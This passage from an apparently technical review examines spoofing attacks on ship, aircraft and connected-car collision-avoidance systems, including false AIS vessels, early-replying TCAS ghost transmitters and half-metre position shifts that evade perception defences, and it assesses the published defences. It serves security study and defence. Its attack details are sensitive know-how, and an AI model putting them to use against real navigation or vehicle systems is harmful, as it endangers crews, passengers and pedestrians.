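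The ship used a planner based on RRT*, an algorithm that grows a tree of randomly sampled routes and keeps improving the best one. The planner computed a new route every 30 seconds and tried to keep the ship about a nautical mile from others. If it couldn't do so within the collision regulations, it looked for a manoeuvre that broke them. If that also failed, it gradually reduced the safety distance.

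A planner that obeys the rules is predictable, so an attacker can steer the ship by reporting a false vessel. Longo and colleagues recorded 1,000 head-on meetings and 100 runs without traffic, then trained a model to place the false vessel where the planner's starboard turn would lead the ship towards a point the attacker had chosen. In 96,780 simulated attacks, the ship passed an average of 470 metres from that point, with a standard deviation of 371 metres. It came within 100 metres when the point was in the areas most favourable to the attacker, which lay close to the route the ship would take in a genuine evasive manoeuvre. The attacker couldn't push the ship more than about 3 kilometres sideways.

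With an error of 470 metres, an attacker could steer a ship into a prohibited area or onto a large shoal, but could not reliably hit a small target. However, the experiment did not compare the attacker's ghost with a randomly placed one, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the attacker's model. The chosen points were all in the area that the ship's evasive manoeuvres normally reach, so almost any convincing ghost would have brought it fairly close to some of them.

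The tests also favoured the attacker in other ways. They used one planner and only head-on meetings, and the planner had no radar or camera to check whether the other ship existed. Longo and colleagues recommend adding those sensors. Haatainen (2026), in *Cyber security risk assessment of navigation sensors in maritime autonomous surface ships*, concludes from the literature and an expert interview that attacking one sensor is fairly easy and cheap, but disabling an autonomous ship's navigation requires attacking several at once. An attacker needs to target several sensors only if the software compares them. The Genoa planner took other ships' positions from AIS alone, so one false source was enough to mislead it.

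### Errors in one's own position

An error in the ship's own receiver can produce the same false CPA. Suppose the other ship in the worked example reports its position correctly, but one's own GNSS fix is 0.9 miles too far to the left. Subtracting the two positions again gives $\mathbf{r} = (1.0, 4)$, and the alarm does not sound. But now every nearby ship's AIS position is 0.9 miles to the right of its radar echo.

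Spoofing can also put many ships at the same false point, as when ships off Gaza appeared to jump to one airport. If a ship and its neighbours all compute that position, AIS shows them almost no distance apart. The crew may then get a burst of false collision alarms, and a program that acts on them may turn the ship to avoid others that are miles away.

The crew can still avoid other ships by radar, but rocks are harder to avoid, as the grounding of *MSC Antonia* suggests.

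*A deep reinforcement learning framework for robust maritime collision avoidance* (Ding, Meng and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in a ship's own position. The researchers trained a policy to avoid other ships using local observations of them, and tested it in head-on, crossing and overtaking situations modelled on the Imazu problems, a standard set of difficult ship encounters. During simulated GPS spoofing, the system compares the GPS position with an estimate from inertial sensors. The reward falls when the two disagree, which is meant to teach the policy to recognise false positions and limit their effect. Ding and colleagues report that the ships kept to safe tracks and avoided collisions under attack in several scenarios.

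This is a promising use of a sensor that doesn't depend on radio signals, but it probably has two weaknesses. A penalty in the reward affects behaviour only through training, so the trained policy can respond to a new attack only if its inputs show the disagreement. The comparison is also less reliable against a slow attack, as other inertial checks are.

The method does not protect a ship against false position reports from other ships, because those reports don't affect whether its own GPS and inertial estimates agree. A policy that passed every spoofing test of this kind could still turn to avoid a ship that isn't there, as the Genoa planner did.

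### The price of a wider margin

A crew that doesn't trust a report can allow more room. If reported positions may be wrong by up to $\delta$ miles and the crew wants an alarm for every true CPA below $D$, it has to set the alarm to $D + \delta$. For a 0.5-mile limit and a possible error of 0.9 miles, the alarm setting is 1.4 miles.

The cost is more alarms for ships that would have passed safely. If ships are spread evenly over open water at a density of $\rho$ per square mile, and their average relative speed is $u$, the number that would pass within $D$ each hour is

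$$N = 2D\rho u$$

With one ship per 20 square miles and a relative speed of 15 knots, an alarm set at 0.5 miles would sound about every 80 minutes, and one set at 1.4 miles about every 29 minutes. Nearly two-thirds of the 1.4-mile alarms would be for ships that would not come within 0.5 miles.

It is much cheaper to widen the margin only for uncertain ships. If these make up a fraction $q$ of the traffic, the rate becomes

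$$N = 2\rho u\,(D + q\delta)$$

With $q = 0.1$, the alarm would sound about every 68 minutes. This group could include ships with a radar echo but no AIS signal, ships that report a position where radar detects nothing, and ships whose AIS report does not match their radar echo.

Too many alarms can lead a crew to ignore them or switch them off. In July 2024 the tanker *Hafnia Nile* hit the anchored tanker *Ceres I* off Malaysia, killing one person. Singapore's investigators found that the alarms for closest point of approach (CPA) and time to CPA (TCPA) were muted on one of *Hafnia Nile*'s radars and disabled on the other (Schuler, 2026, *Fatal South China Sea Collision*). The officer was exhausted and had left the wheelhouse to do paperwork. The ship was heading through a gap of only 0.7 miles between two vessels, so even a perfect passage would have brought it within 0.35 miles of at least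 one. An alarm set to 0.5 miles would have sounded even then, and a wider setting would not have helped.

A ship that waits for better evidence also has to make a larger turn. The ship in the worked example needs to turn 32 degrees to pass a mile clear if it acts at 4 miles, and 66 degrees if it acts at 2 miles. The simulated ship in Genoa turned at no more than 0.2 degrees a second. At that rate, the later turn would take five and a half of the remaining six minutes, so the ship couldn't pass a mile clear by turning that late.

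By contrast, turning 32 degrees for a ghost and then returning to the original track adds about 0.6 miles, or under four minutes at 10 knots. In open water, that delay is worth accepting to avoid even a very unlikely collision. In a narrow channel, the same turn could put the ship aground or in front of a real vessel.

Slowing down is a useful compromise when the crew can't tell whether a ship is real. If the ship in the example slows from 10 knots to 5, the TCPA rises from 12 minutes to 16. The CPA doesn't change, so the danger remains, but the crew gets four more minutes to check the radar, take bearings and call the other ship. The Genoa planner kept a constant speed and could only turn.

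In open water, a ship that tracks the other vessel on radar and keeps a reasonable margin should be fairly safe from a false report. If its alarm is set to sound when a vessel is predicted to pass within 0.5 miles, a false report can hide a collision only by making the predicted pass wider than that, and an error that large would usually be obvious on radar. In a channel where ships routinely pass 0.1 miles apart, much smaller errors matter, and there may be no room for a wider margin.

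## How do airliners cope with silent and invented aircraft?

In early 2025, pilots near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport encountered a silent aircraft and then an invented one. On 29 January, an Army helicopter that wasn't broadcasting its position collided with an airliner, and 67 people died. On 1 March, crews approaching the same airport received urgent collision warnings about an aircraft that no pilot or controller could find.

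An airline crew has seconds to check a doubtful report, while a ship's officer often has minutes to check one against radar. Airliners therefore carry TCAS, which interrogates nearby transponders, measures their range and, if a collision seems likely, issues an instruction to climb or descend that the crew must follow at once. TCAS works well when an aircraft has stopped broadcasting its position but its transponder still replies, though it works badly when a transmitter imitates a transponder.

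### How TCAS locates another aircraft

A transponder is a radio that answers interrogations from radar stations and other aircraft. Modern ones, called Mode S, also announce a unique 24-bit address from time to time. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, describe the exchange that follows. TCAS picks up the address and sends that aircraft an interrogation. The transponder waits 128 microseconds, then replies with its altitude. TCAS times the whole exchange, subtracts the wait and converts the rest into a distance:

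$$R = \frac{c}{2}\,(\Delta T - 128\ \mu\text{s})$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta T$ is the time between sending the interrogation and receiving the reply. If the other aircraft is one nautical mile away, the signals spend 12.4 microseconds travelling, so the reply arrives after 140.4 microseconds. An error of one microsecond changes the calculated range by 150 metres.

TCAS estimates another aircraft's bearing from the direction of its reply, but the estimate can be wrong by up to 27 degrees, according to *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026). The other aircraft reports its own altitude and address, and TCAS can't verify either. The Army helicopter was transmitting the wrong address because of a broken solder joint, and TCAS still warned the airliner's crew about the helicopter. A wrong address rarely matters for avoiding a collision, but the same lack of verification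 means that TCAS treats anything that replies correctly as an aircraft.

The range is harder to falsify, but the formula assumes that the transponder waited the standard time before replying. A transmitter can therefore appear farther away by replying late or closer by replying early.

TCAS also interrogates older Mode C transponders, which reply with an altitude after 3 microseconds and have no address. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so the crew depends on controllers' radar and their own eyes. Cameras of the kind tested in AirTrack cannot replace these because they are reliable only at short range.

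### From a warning to an instruction

TCAS gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. Both depend mainly on the estimated time to the closest approach:

$$\tau = \frac{R - D^2/R}{v}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $D$ is a minimum distance. TCAS issues an alert when $\tau$ falls below a limit, or when the aircraft are within $D$ of each other, provided that their altitudes are also close or converging quickly.

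The limits vary with altitude. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues list these:

| Altitude | Traffic advisory: time limit and $D$ | Resolution advisory: time limit and $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft | 20 s, 0.30 miles | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft | 25 s, 0.33 miles | 15 s, 0.20 miles |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s, 0.48 miles | 20 s, 0.35 miles |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s, 0.75 miles | 25 s, 0.55 miles |
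| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s, 1.00 mile | 30 s, 0.80 miles |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s, 1.30 miles | 35 s, 1.10 miles |

The term with $D$ matters when aircraft converge slowly. Suppose two airliners at 8,000 feet are closing at 30 knots. A plain 40-second limit would delay the traffic advisory until they were a third of a mile apart. With the formula, the advisory comes at 0.93 miles. At a closing speed of 480 knots, the term makes little difference, and the advisory comes at about 5.4 miles.

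A resolution advisory also requires the predicted vertical separation at the closest point to be below a limit of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend. If the other aircraft has only a basic transponder, TCAS chooses a direction by itself.

TCAS gives no resolution advisories near the ground, which for a descending aircraft means below 900 feet. The designers wanted to avoid nuisance instructions during normal landings, because aircraft often pass close to each other around airports.

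### The collision on 29 January 2025

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. The board's chairwoman gave the full analysis in testimony (Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was approaching from the south at night. The tower controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, which took the jet across a helicopter route along the Potomac. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south on that route. The two aircraft collided 278 feet above sea level, about 2,500 feet from the runway.

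The most harmful false report that night was probably spoken. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the airliner in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The controller, who had no way to check what the pilot was looking at, agreed both times. But the flight recorders indicate that the helicopter crew never knew a collision was coming. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it. The NTSB thinks the helicopter's instructor probably had the same habit.

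The helicopter was also mostly silent electronically. The rules allowed it to fly without ADS-B Out because its route counted as sensitive. About eight minutes before the collision, the crew switched the transponder to Mode S, which should have started the ADS-B broadcasts, but none went out because the broadcast function was off and the time source was set incorrectly. Investigators found no ADS-B record of this helicopter since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023, so the fault had probably gone unnoticed for almost two years. Inspectors then found wrong time-source settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion.

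However, the helicopter's transponder still replied to interrogations, so the controller could see the helicopter on radar and the airliner's TCAS could track it. The NTSB therefore concluded that the missing ADS-B broadcasts did not contribute to the accident. The airliner had no ADS-B In, so its crew could not have received the broadcasts.

TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory 19.2 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.05 miles apart, which implies an average closing speed of 197 knots. At that speed, the formula's low-altitude settings produce an alert about 21 seconds before impact, so TCAS worked roughly as intended.

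The warning didn't help. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and both were busy lining up with the runway. For the next nine seconds the helicopter was in front of dense city lights. It also barely moved in the pilots' view, as is usual on a collision course. The crew reacted about one second before impact.

No resolution advisory followed, because the airliner was at about 450 feet and descending. With the settings for the next altitude band, the same formula would have triggered one about 16 seconds before the collision, leaving about 11 seconds to climb after a five-second reaction.

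FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports the NTSB's finding that the accident probably happened because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) placed helicopter routes too close to runway approaches and failed to review them properly, and because pilots were relied on too heavily to separate themselves by eye. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33. The NTSB did not blame the equipment for the accident.

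### Would better equipment have given more time?

The NTSB simulated several other systems in the same encounter:

| System | Who gets the alert | Time before collision | Did it need the helicopter's ADS-B broadcasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, as flown | Airliner | 19 s | No |
| ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS for airliners | Airliner | About 27 s | No |
| Spoken alerts based on ADS-B In | Airliner | 59 s and 35 s | Not stated |
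| Traffic app on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Helicopter | 48 s | No, it used the airliner's |

The 59-second figure has attracted the most attention, but it is hard to interpret. The first alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending". The helicopter was broadcasting nothing, so an ADS-B In receiver could not have got that information directly from it. The simulation may have assumed a working broadcast, or it may have used the relay service through which US ground stations can pass on the radar positions of silent aircraft. Homendy doesn't specify which. If it assumed a working broadcast, the extra 40 seconds required both new equipment on the airliner and a repaired transponder on the helicopter.

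The ACAS Xa result is clearer, because the NTSB states that no ADS-B information from the helicopter was available. The improvement was only about eight seconds. However, the two systems also use different rules for when to alert, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the missing broadcasts.

The 48-second alert didn't depend on the helicopter's transmitter, because the airliner was broadcasting normally. Slides from the NTSB (2026) show that the helicopter's pilots had tablets connected to an ADS-B receiver. But they were flying low at night with night-vision goggles and probably weren't looking at the tablets, which crews strapped to their thighs. No sound from the app would have reached their helmets.

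The largest improvement in the NTSB's simulations came from letting ACAS Xa issue instructions (resolution advisories) down to 300 feet, which reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft still in development, reduced the risk by more than half without changing the airliner's cut-off altitude. The NTSB recommended both kinds of ACAS X, a study of lower cut-off altitudes, and ADS-B In for every aircraft in airspace where ADS-B Out is required.

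### The alerts on 1 March 2025

On the morning of 1 March, aircraft approaching runway 19 at the same airport began to report TCAS alerts about traffic that wasn't there, and the alerts continued for three hours. Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the events from recorded radio calls and from messages that aircraft broadcast automatically during a resolution advisory. They identified ten affected aircraft. Eight received resolution advisories, and three abandoned their landings.

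The eight aircraft sent 110 of these messages, which describe much the same intruder. It appeared as an old Mode C transponder at a pressure altitude of 2,300 feet in all but four messages. Its median range was 0.2 miles, and every valid range was within a mile. It was usually ahead and slightly to the left. One crew placed it 600 feet above them, and TCAS issued descend commands to crews at roughly 1,200 feet. The weather was clear enough for visual approaches, but no pilot saw another aircraft and controllers saw nothing on radar.

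Longo and colleagues first rule out a fault on board. The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and were built between 2004 and 2021, so it is very unlikely that they all developed the same fault on the same morning.

If the intruder had been a real object that stayed in one place, circles drawn around each airliner at the reported range would all cross at its position. The circles have no common crossing point, so the intruder seemed to move along with each airliner in turn. A real aircraft doing that within a mile should have been visible, and a drone would have had to match each airliner's speed while holding the same altitude for hours. The remaining explanation is a transmitter on the ground that replied early and so appeared much closer than it was.

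To test this, the team built a transmitter that used the older Mode C replies and tried it in a shielded enclosure. It reduced the apparent range by 1.9 kilometres, and they calculate that a more aggressive version could reduce it by about 3.5 kilometres. The experiment makes the explanation physically plausible, since a transmitter two kilometres away could appear almost on top of an airliner, but it can't show that anyone used this method in March.

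### An attack or government equipment?

Longo and colleagues claim in their introduction to show that a live cyberattack on TCAS has already happened. Later they describe the events as consistent with an attack and warn that locating a transmitter doesn't establish who operated it or why. The later, more cautious wording fits their evidence much better.

Members of the House transportation committee gave a rival explanation in an April 2025 letter, written after an FAA briefing. They wrote that the FAA's spectrum analysis had traced the interference to counter-drone equipment, which the Secret Service had deployed near the approach path. They count ten resolution advisories rather than eight, and include Coast Guard aircraft.

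Both explanations attribute the alerts to a transmitter on the ground, but they differ over whether anyone meant to deceive the airliners. Aireon, which tracks aircraft from satellites, also thought the source could be a ground transmitter "used for testing or spoofing". Government equipment seems the more likely source, because the FAA's finding came from measuring radio signals and the researchers' own location estimate is close to restricted airspace. But the letter reports that finding second-hand and doesn't explain how counter-drone equipment came to imitate a transponder. Longo and colleagues suggest that such equipment could do so deliberately to keep aircraft away, or that a hostile state could place a transmitter in the area to cast suspicion on the US government. They present no direct evidence for either.

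For the crews, the cause made no immediate difference, because pilots have to follow TCAS in both cases.

### Tracing the transmitter

The team's proposed defence uses the messages that aircraft already broadcast during a resolution advisory. For a Mode C intruder, these include its altitude, range and bearing. The program uses the first alert to make 1,000 guesses at the transmitter's location. With each new alert, it gives more weight to guesses that fit the reported bearing and range, allowing for the chance that the transmitter made itself appear closer than it is. It then replaces poor guesses with new ones near those that fit.

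In simulations, the median error was between 332 metres and 1.2 kilometres, and was larger when the transmitter could falsify its range by more. If the transmitter moved, the program usually gave a very large search area, so investigators would know that the program's assumptions were wrong.

These simulations were probably too favourable, because they replaced only 10% of bearings with random values, while about 33% of the bearings in the March data were outliers. Longo and colleagues nevertheless call the 10% figure conservative.

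For the real events, the program's best estimate of the transmitter's position was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, a restricted area near the approach. The team gives P-56B a likelihood of 94.1%, which means that the average probability density in a circle over P-56B was 94.1% of the density in a circle of the same size over the best estimate. This figure is not the probability that the transmitter was in P-56B.

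Within 40 minutes of the start, after alerts from two aircraft, the program had narrowed the transmitter's location to a 33% confidence region of 4.3 square kilometres. By the program's calculation, the transmitter was therefore twice as likely to be outside this region as inside it. Under the bell-shaped distribution that the team used to draw the region, a 95% region would cover about 32 square kilometres, which would still be a useful start for a search team with direction-finding equipment.

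The method doesn't work automatically against a ghost that imitates a Mode S transponder, because the broadcast contains only the intruder's address. The team proposes adding range and bearing to these messages and also sending them for traffic advisories. This would help authorities find a transmitter sooner, though the first few crews would still receive false instructions.

### Earlier attacks in the laboratory and in simulation

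Researchers had suspected for years that TCAS was vulnerable, but their equipment replied too slowly to make a false aircraft appear nearby. Longo and colleagues reported the first working radio attacks in 2024. In a laboratory, they made a certified TCAS unit issue resolution advisories in response to false aircraft on a collision course. They calculated that the attack could work from up to 4.2 kilometres away. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, called such attacks unlikely outside a laboratory.

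Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) had already studied the effect of ghosts on ACAS X in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. TCAS follows a long list of hand-written rules, while ACAS X looks up a score for each possible action in tables that engineers compute in advance. The researchers ran the official ACAS X code on 6,000 real flight paths around six airports. A simulated attacker on the ground chose what altitude to report but replied with the normal timing, so the ghost's range was the attacker's true distance.

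The attacker triggered a resolution advisory on 44% of the flight paths, ranging from 19% at Washington Dulles to 63% at London Heathrow. The rate was 79% for flights that began and ended between 2,350 and 13,306 feet, where an aircraft can stay close to a ground transmitter long enough for the attack to work. On average, the aircraft deviated by 590 feet from its original path. Controllers normally consider that an aircraft has left its assigned altitude when it deviates by 300 feet, and aircraft waiting in a holding stack usually fly 1,000 feet apart.

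These percentages describe a well-prepared attacker. For each flight, the program adjusted the ghost's altitude, climb rate and position over up to 20 rounds and counted the best result. A real attacker would have to choose the ghost's path without replaying the flight. The simulated attacker also stood directly under the flight path. Smith and colleagues later misleadingly call the 44% the success rate of "random attacks".

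The attacker couldn't steer an aircraft precisely. A climbing aircraft often had to level off, while a descending one might level off or descend faster. Nearby aircraft's own collision avoidance systems would also respond, so the wider effects would be hard to predict. Smith and colleagues consider a mid-air collision unlikely and disruption much more likely.

### Obey at once or check first?

Pilots must obey resolution advisories because of a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. One crew received a TCAS advisory to descend and the other received one to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated. Under current international guidance, pilots should respond within five seconds to the first advisory and within 2.5 seconds to any later one. They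 may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. Some aircraft fly the manoeuvre automatically.

Checking uses up time that the crew needs for the manoeuvre. Suppose an advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach and the aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If we ignore the time it takes to start climbing, a five-second response gives

$$(25 - 5) \times 25 = 500 \text{ feet}$$

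of extra separation. If the crew spends another ten seconds checking, they gain only 250 feet. At low altitude, with 15 seconds' notice, the same ten-second check would leave no time to climb at all.

The checks available in the cockpit are also poor at telling a ghost from a real aircraft, as the two events at Washington show:

| Evidence | 29 January: real helicopter | 1 March: no aircraft found |
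|---|---|---|
| Pilots looking outside | Saw nothing until about a second before impact | Saw nothing |
| ADS-B | No broadcast from the helicopter | Intruder appeared to have only an old transponder |
| TCAS | Nearby aircraft at a plausible altitude | Nearby aircraft at a plausible altitude |
| Controllers' radar | Showed the helicopter | Showed nothing |

Only the controllers' radar clearly distinguished the real aircraft in January from the invented aircraft in March. A crew that ignored an alert because they saw nothing outside, or because the intruder wasn't broadcasting ADS-B, would have been right in March, but the same reasoning would have been wrong in January. Crews can ask a controller, but that takes several seconds even on a quiet frequency. The controller in January was handling up to 12 aircraft and took about six seconds to respond to his own conflict alert.

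So a crew has strong reason to obey a single advisory even if it suspects the other aircraft is a ghost. A needless climb can injure passengers or disturb other traffic, but ignoring an advisory about a real aircraft can lead to a collision that kills everyone on board.

The argument is weaker when false alerts continue. In simulator tests that Smith and colleagues describe, pilots who thought TCAS was faulty tended to switch it to traffic advisories only, or to standby. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) also reports that repeated false alerts lead crews to do this. The aircraft then has no resolution advisories against real traffic, so an attacker could do lasting harm without causing a dangerous manoeuvre.

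Controllers have a similar problem with their own alarms. In the half hour before the January collision, the conflict alert sounded during 18 of the controller's transmissions. Research that Homendy cites estimates that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisances.

It would be better to check alerts before they reach the crew, or on the ground while the crew respond. Smith and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could monitor signal strength, direction and movement. In their simulations, the ghost's positions clustered above the transmitter, unlike those of a real aeroplane in flight. They recommend warning the crew that a track looks abnormal but not deleting the track, because it might still be real. On the ground, controllers could compare each resolution advisory with radar. After two or three unexplained advisories in the same place, they could send later arrivals by another route, so that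 those crews never have to decide whether to trust TCAS.

Lowering the altitude at which the system stops giving instructions involves a similar trade-off. A cut-off of 300 feet would probably have helped the airliner in January. But in March, the existing 900-foot cut-off prevented the ghost from triggering instructions below that height. With a lower cut-off, crews could have received false instructions much closer to the ground, with less time to recover.

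## What happens when cars share what they see and one of them lies?

An aircrew has to obey a TCAS instruction before anyone can check it. A connected car may be better placed, because its software can often compare reports from several other cars that see the same stretch of road. But in collaborative perception, cars report the people and vehicles around them as well as themselves, so one car that sends false reports can falsify the position of anyone nearby. In simulation, the best defences catch most attempts to invent or hide an object, but they do much worse when a report is only slightly wrong. In one 2026 study, existing defences caught at most 13% of attacks that shifted a real car's reported position by up to half a metre.

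### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 21 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. A car coming the other way may have seen the pedestrian earlier. If it shares what it sees while the first car is still 40 metres from the pedestrian, the first car can stop with room to spare.

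The partner's report is useful because the receiving car can't see the pedestrian, but for the same reason the receiving car can't check the report. If the partner leaves the pedestrian out, the receiving car is no worse off than it would be alone, as long as it drives as carefully as it would without the report.

A false message can interfere with what a car detects through its own sensors, leaving it worse off than if it had received no messages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Among Us* on a simulated junction with six cars. A car detected objects with an average precision of 63.5% using only its own sensors and 81.3% with five honest partners. When one of the five lied and the car had no defence, its average precision fell to 39.7%.

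### Raw data, features or boxes

Cars can share raw sensor data, such as the cloud of points from a lidar. This gives the receiver the most information but needs more bandwidth than radio links can realistically provide. A liar has to invent points that look like a real scan, and the receiver can check whether those points make physical sense. For instance, a car should block the lidar's view of the road behind it.

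At the other extreme, cars can share a list of detected objects, each with a box showing its position and size. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* that existing SAE and ETSI message standards support this. Lying is easiest here, because the sender only has to add, delete or edit an entry, but the receiver can read each entry and compare it with other lists.

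Most research concerns a third option, in which cars share learned features. A neural network in each car turns the car's scan into a grid of numbers that represents the surrounding area from above. The receiving car combines the grids, then runs the last part of the network to find objects. Sharing features uses less bandwidth than sharing raw data and keeps more detail than sharing boxes.

People can't read the numerical features that cars share, so moderate changes to them may go unnoticed, as Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *CP-uniGuard*. Producing a chosen false result is difficult because the liar's features compete with those from honest cars. However, the cars usually run the same network, so the liar can study its own copy.

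### What a liar might want

An attacker's simplest aims are to add an object that isn't there, which may make the victim brake unnecessarily, or to remove a real one. Liu and colleagues simulated a car turning left across traffic, with an oncoming vehicle hidden from its view. When the attack kept removing that vehicle from the information the car received, the two collided.

A lying car can also report a real object slightly out of position. The victim may then brake for a car in the next lane that only appears to be drifting across, or fail to brake in time for a stopped car that partly blocks the lane but appears to be out of the way.

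In all these cases the liar is a genuine participant with valid credentials, so signed messages don't help.

### Comparing occupied and free space

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes a defence called CAD. Each car divides the road around it into areas that are occupied, free to drive through or out of view, and broadcasts this map. Every car then makes two checks. First, it looks for places that one car marks as occupied and another marks as free, which means one of them is faulty or lying, and it treats those places as unknown. Second, it compares the combined map with the detected objects. A detected car should stand on occupied ground, and occupied ground on the road should contain a detected object.

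This works only if an honest car can see the disputed place. It also has to allow for some mismatch, because maps from honest cars never agree exactly. If two cars scan a tenth of a second apart, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h will be 1.4 metres further along in the second scan.

The tolerance allows small lies to go undetected. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 7.2 square metres of free road. Reporting a real car of that size half a metre to the side of its true position covers only 2 square metres of free road. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives CAD's threshold as about 2.7 square metres in one place and 1.7 in another. In the paper's tests, CAD caught only 4.6% of shifts below half a metre.

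### Sampling partners until the results agree

Li and colleagues' defence, ROBOSAC, checks partners' data against the car's own view. The car first detects objects with its own sensors. It then picks a random group of partners, adds their features and detects objects again. If the two results are similar enough, it accepts the group. Otherwise it tries another random group, and if it runs out of time it uses its own sensors alone.

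The cost depends on how often a random group contains no liars. Suppose a car has 10 partners, 3 of them lying, and wants a group of 4. The chance that a group is clean is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{35}{210} = \frac{1}{6}$$

After $N$ draws, the chance of having found at least one clean group is $1 - (5/6)^N$. This reaches 99% at 26 draws.

Li and colleagues' formula gives 17 draws because it uses a separate 70% chance of being honest for each member of the group. But each honest partner the car picks leaves fewer honest ones to choose from, so the actual chance of finding a clean group in 17 draws is about 95.5%.

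The same error shows up in the paper's experiments. With one liar among five partners and groups of four, the formula predicted a 99% chance of success within nine draws, but the car succeeded 89% of the time. An exact count gives 87%.

Each draw takes about 27 milliseconds on the graphics card used in the experiments, so 26 draws take 0.7 seconds. At five frames a second, a car has time for at most seven draws per frame, which gives it a 72% chance of finding a clean group in this example. A car that keeps the same partners needs to search only once, but in traffic the partners keep changing. The car could settle for groups of two, which need only 8 draws for 99% confidence, but they would help it less.

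ROBOSAC's main advantage is that it doesn't need examples of the attack. Li and colleagues compared it with a network they had trained to resist one type of attack. The trained network scored 75.6% against that type but 43.2% against another. ROBOSAC scored 77.9% and 74.5%, respectively.

It needs a correct view from the car's own sensors and an estimate of how many partners are lying. Li and colleagues estimate the number of liars by first trusting every partner, then trying smaller groups. Hu and colleagues' method doesn't need this number in advance and adjusts its threshold as conditions change.

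A harder problem is that a useful partner should disagree with the car's own view, because it reports things the car can't see. If the car rejected every group that revealed a hidden pedestrian, sharing would be pointless. The test therefore has to accept a few differences, and a liar who changes only one object can pass. Li and colleagues foresaw this weakness, although they knew of no such attack in 2023. When Liu and colleagues later tested ROBOSAC against liars who hid or invented one to three objects, it rejected the liar in only 2–6% of cases, about as often as it rejected honest partners.

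### Measuring differences between features

Other defences look for unusual features before or while the car combines them. MADE leaves out one partner and compares the resulting change in the combined features with the changes that honest partners cause. LUCIA measures how far each partner's features are from the others' and gives outliers less weight. CP-Guard+ trains a classifier to separate honest partners' features from those of malicious partners, so it needs examples of both and may miss a new kind of attack.

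These methods can work well when an attack alters much of the grid. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LUCIA caught 91% of liars that used such an attack to remove one object. When liars removed an object with either of two more localised attacks, it caught 30–31% of them, hardly more than the 27–28% of honest partners it wrongly flagged.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the grid has about 140,000 locations and moving one car changes around 50 of them. They explain that LUCIA averages the difference over the whole grid, so its trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

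### If the car's own view may be false

All these defences rely to some extent on the car's own view, which may be a mistake, because an attacker can feed false signals to its lidar from outside the car. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the car's own features as possibly false too. It uses the previous frame as the reference, because traffic changes little in a fraction of a second. In its tests, the similarity between consecutive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one.

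In each frame the method splits all the cars into two groups and checks each group's result against the previous frame. If the split is random and there are $k$ liars, the chance that a group contains none of them is roughly $2^{-k}$. The method can therefore estimate the number of liars from the share of checks that pass, $\eta$:

$$k \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta}$$

If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two liars. A Bayesian estimate then flags the cars that are hardly ever in a passing group as the likely liars. The method needs about 2.5 checks per frame on average, however many cars take part, and it restored precision to 79–87% of its level before the attack.

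The method assumes that the first frame is correct and that a lie changes the picture a lot. It measures similarity as the number of matching objects divided by the number of distinct objects in the two frames. If 20 objects stay the same and a liar adds one, the similarity is 20/21, or 95%, which is higher than normal, so the lie would pass. A lie introduced gradually would probably pass too, since each slightly false frame becomes the reference for the next.

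### Moving a real car by half a metre

Zhang and colleagues tested false position shifts small enough for most of these defences to tolerate. The attacker controlled one participating car and could falsify another vehicle's position by at most 0.5 metres in any frame. The attacker had a copy of the perception network but didn't know which tracking and prediction software the victim used.

An error of half a metre can matter because a car predicts where other vehicles are going from how their positions change. If a vehicle in the next lane appears to move half a metre sideways in 0.2 seconds, it appears to be moving sideways at 2.5 metres a second. At that speed, it would move 5 metres in two seconds, more than the width of a lane. Real tracking software smooths out much of this apparent movement. In the study, the tracking error was about 1.4 metres, and the prediction software typically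 increased it to between 3 and 5 metres.

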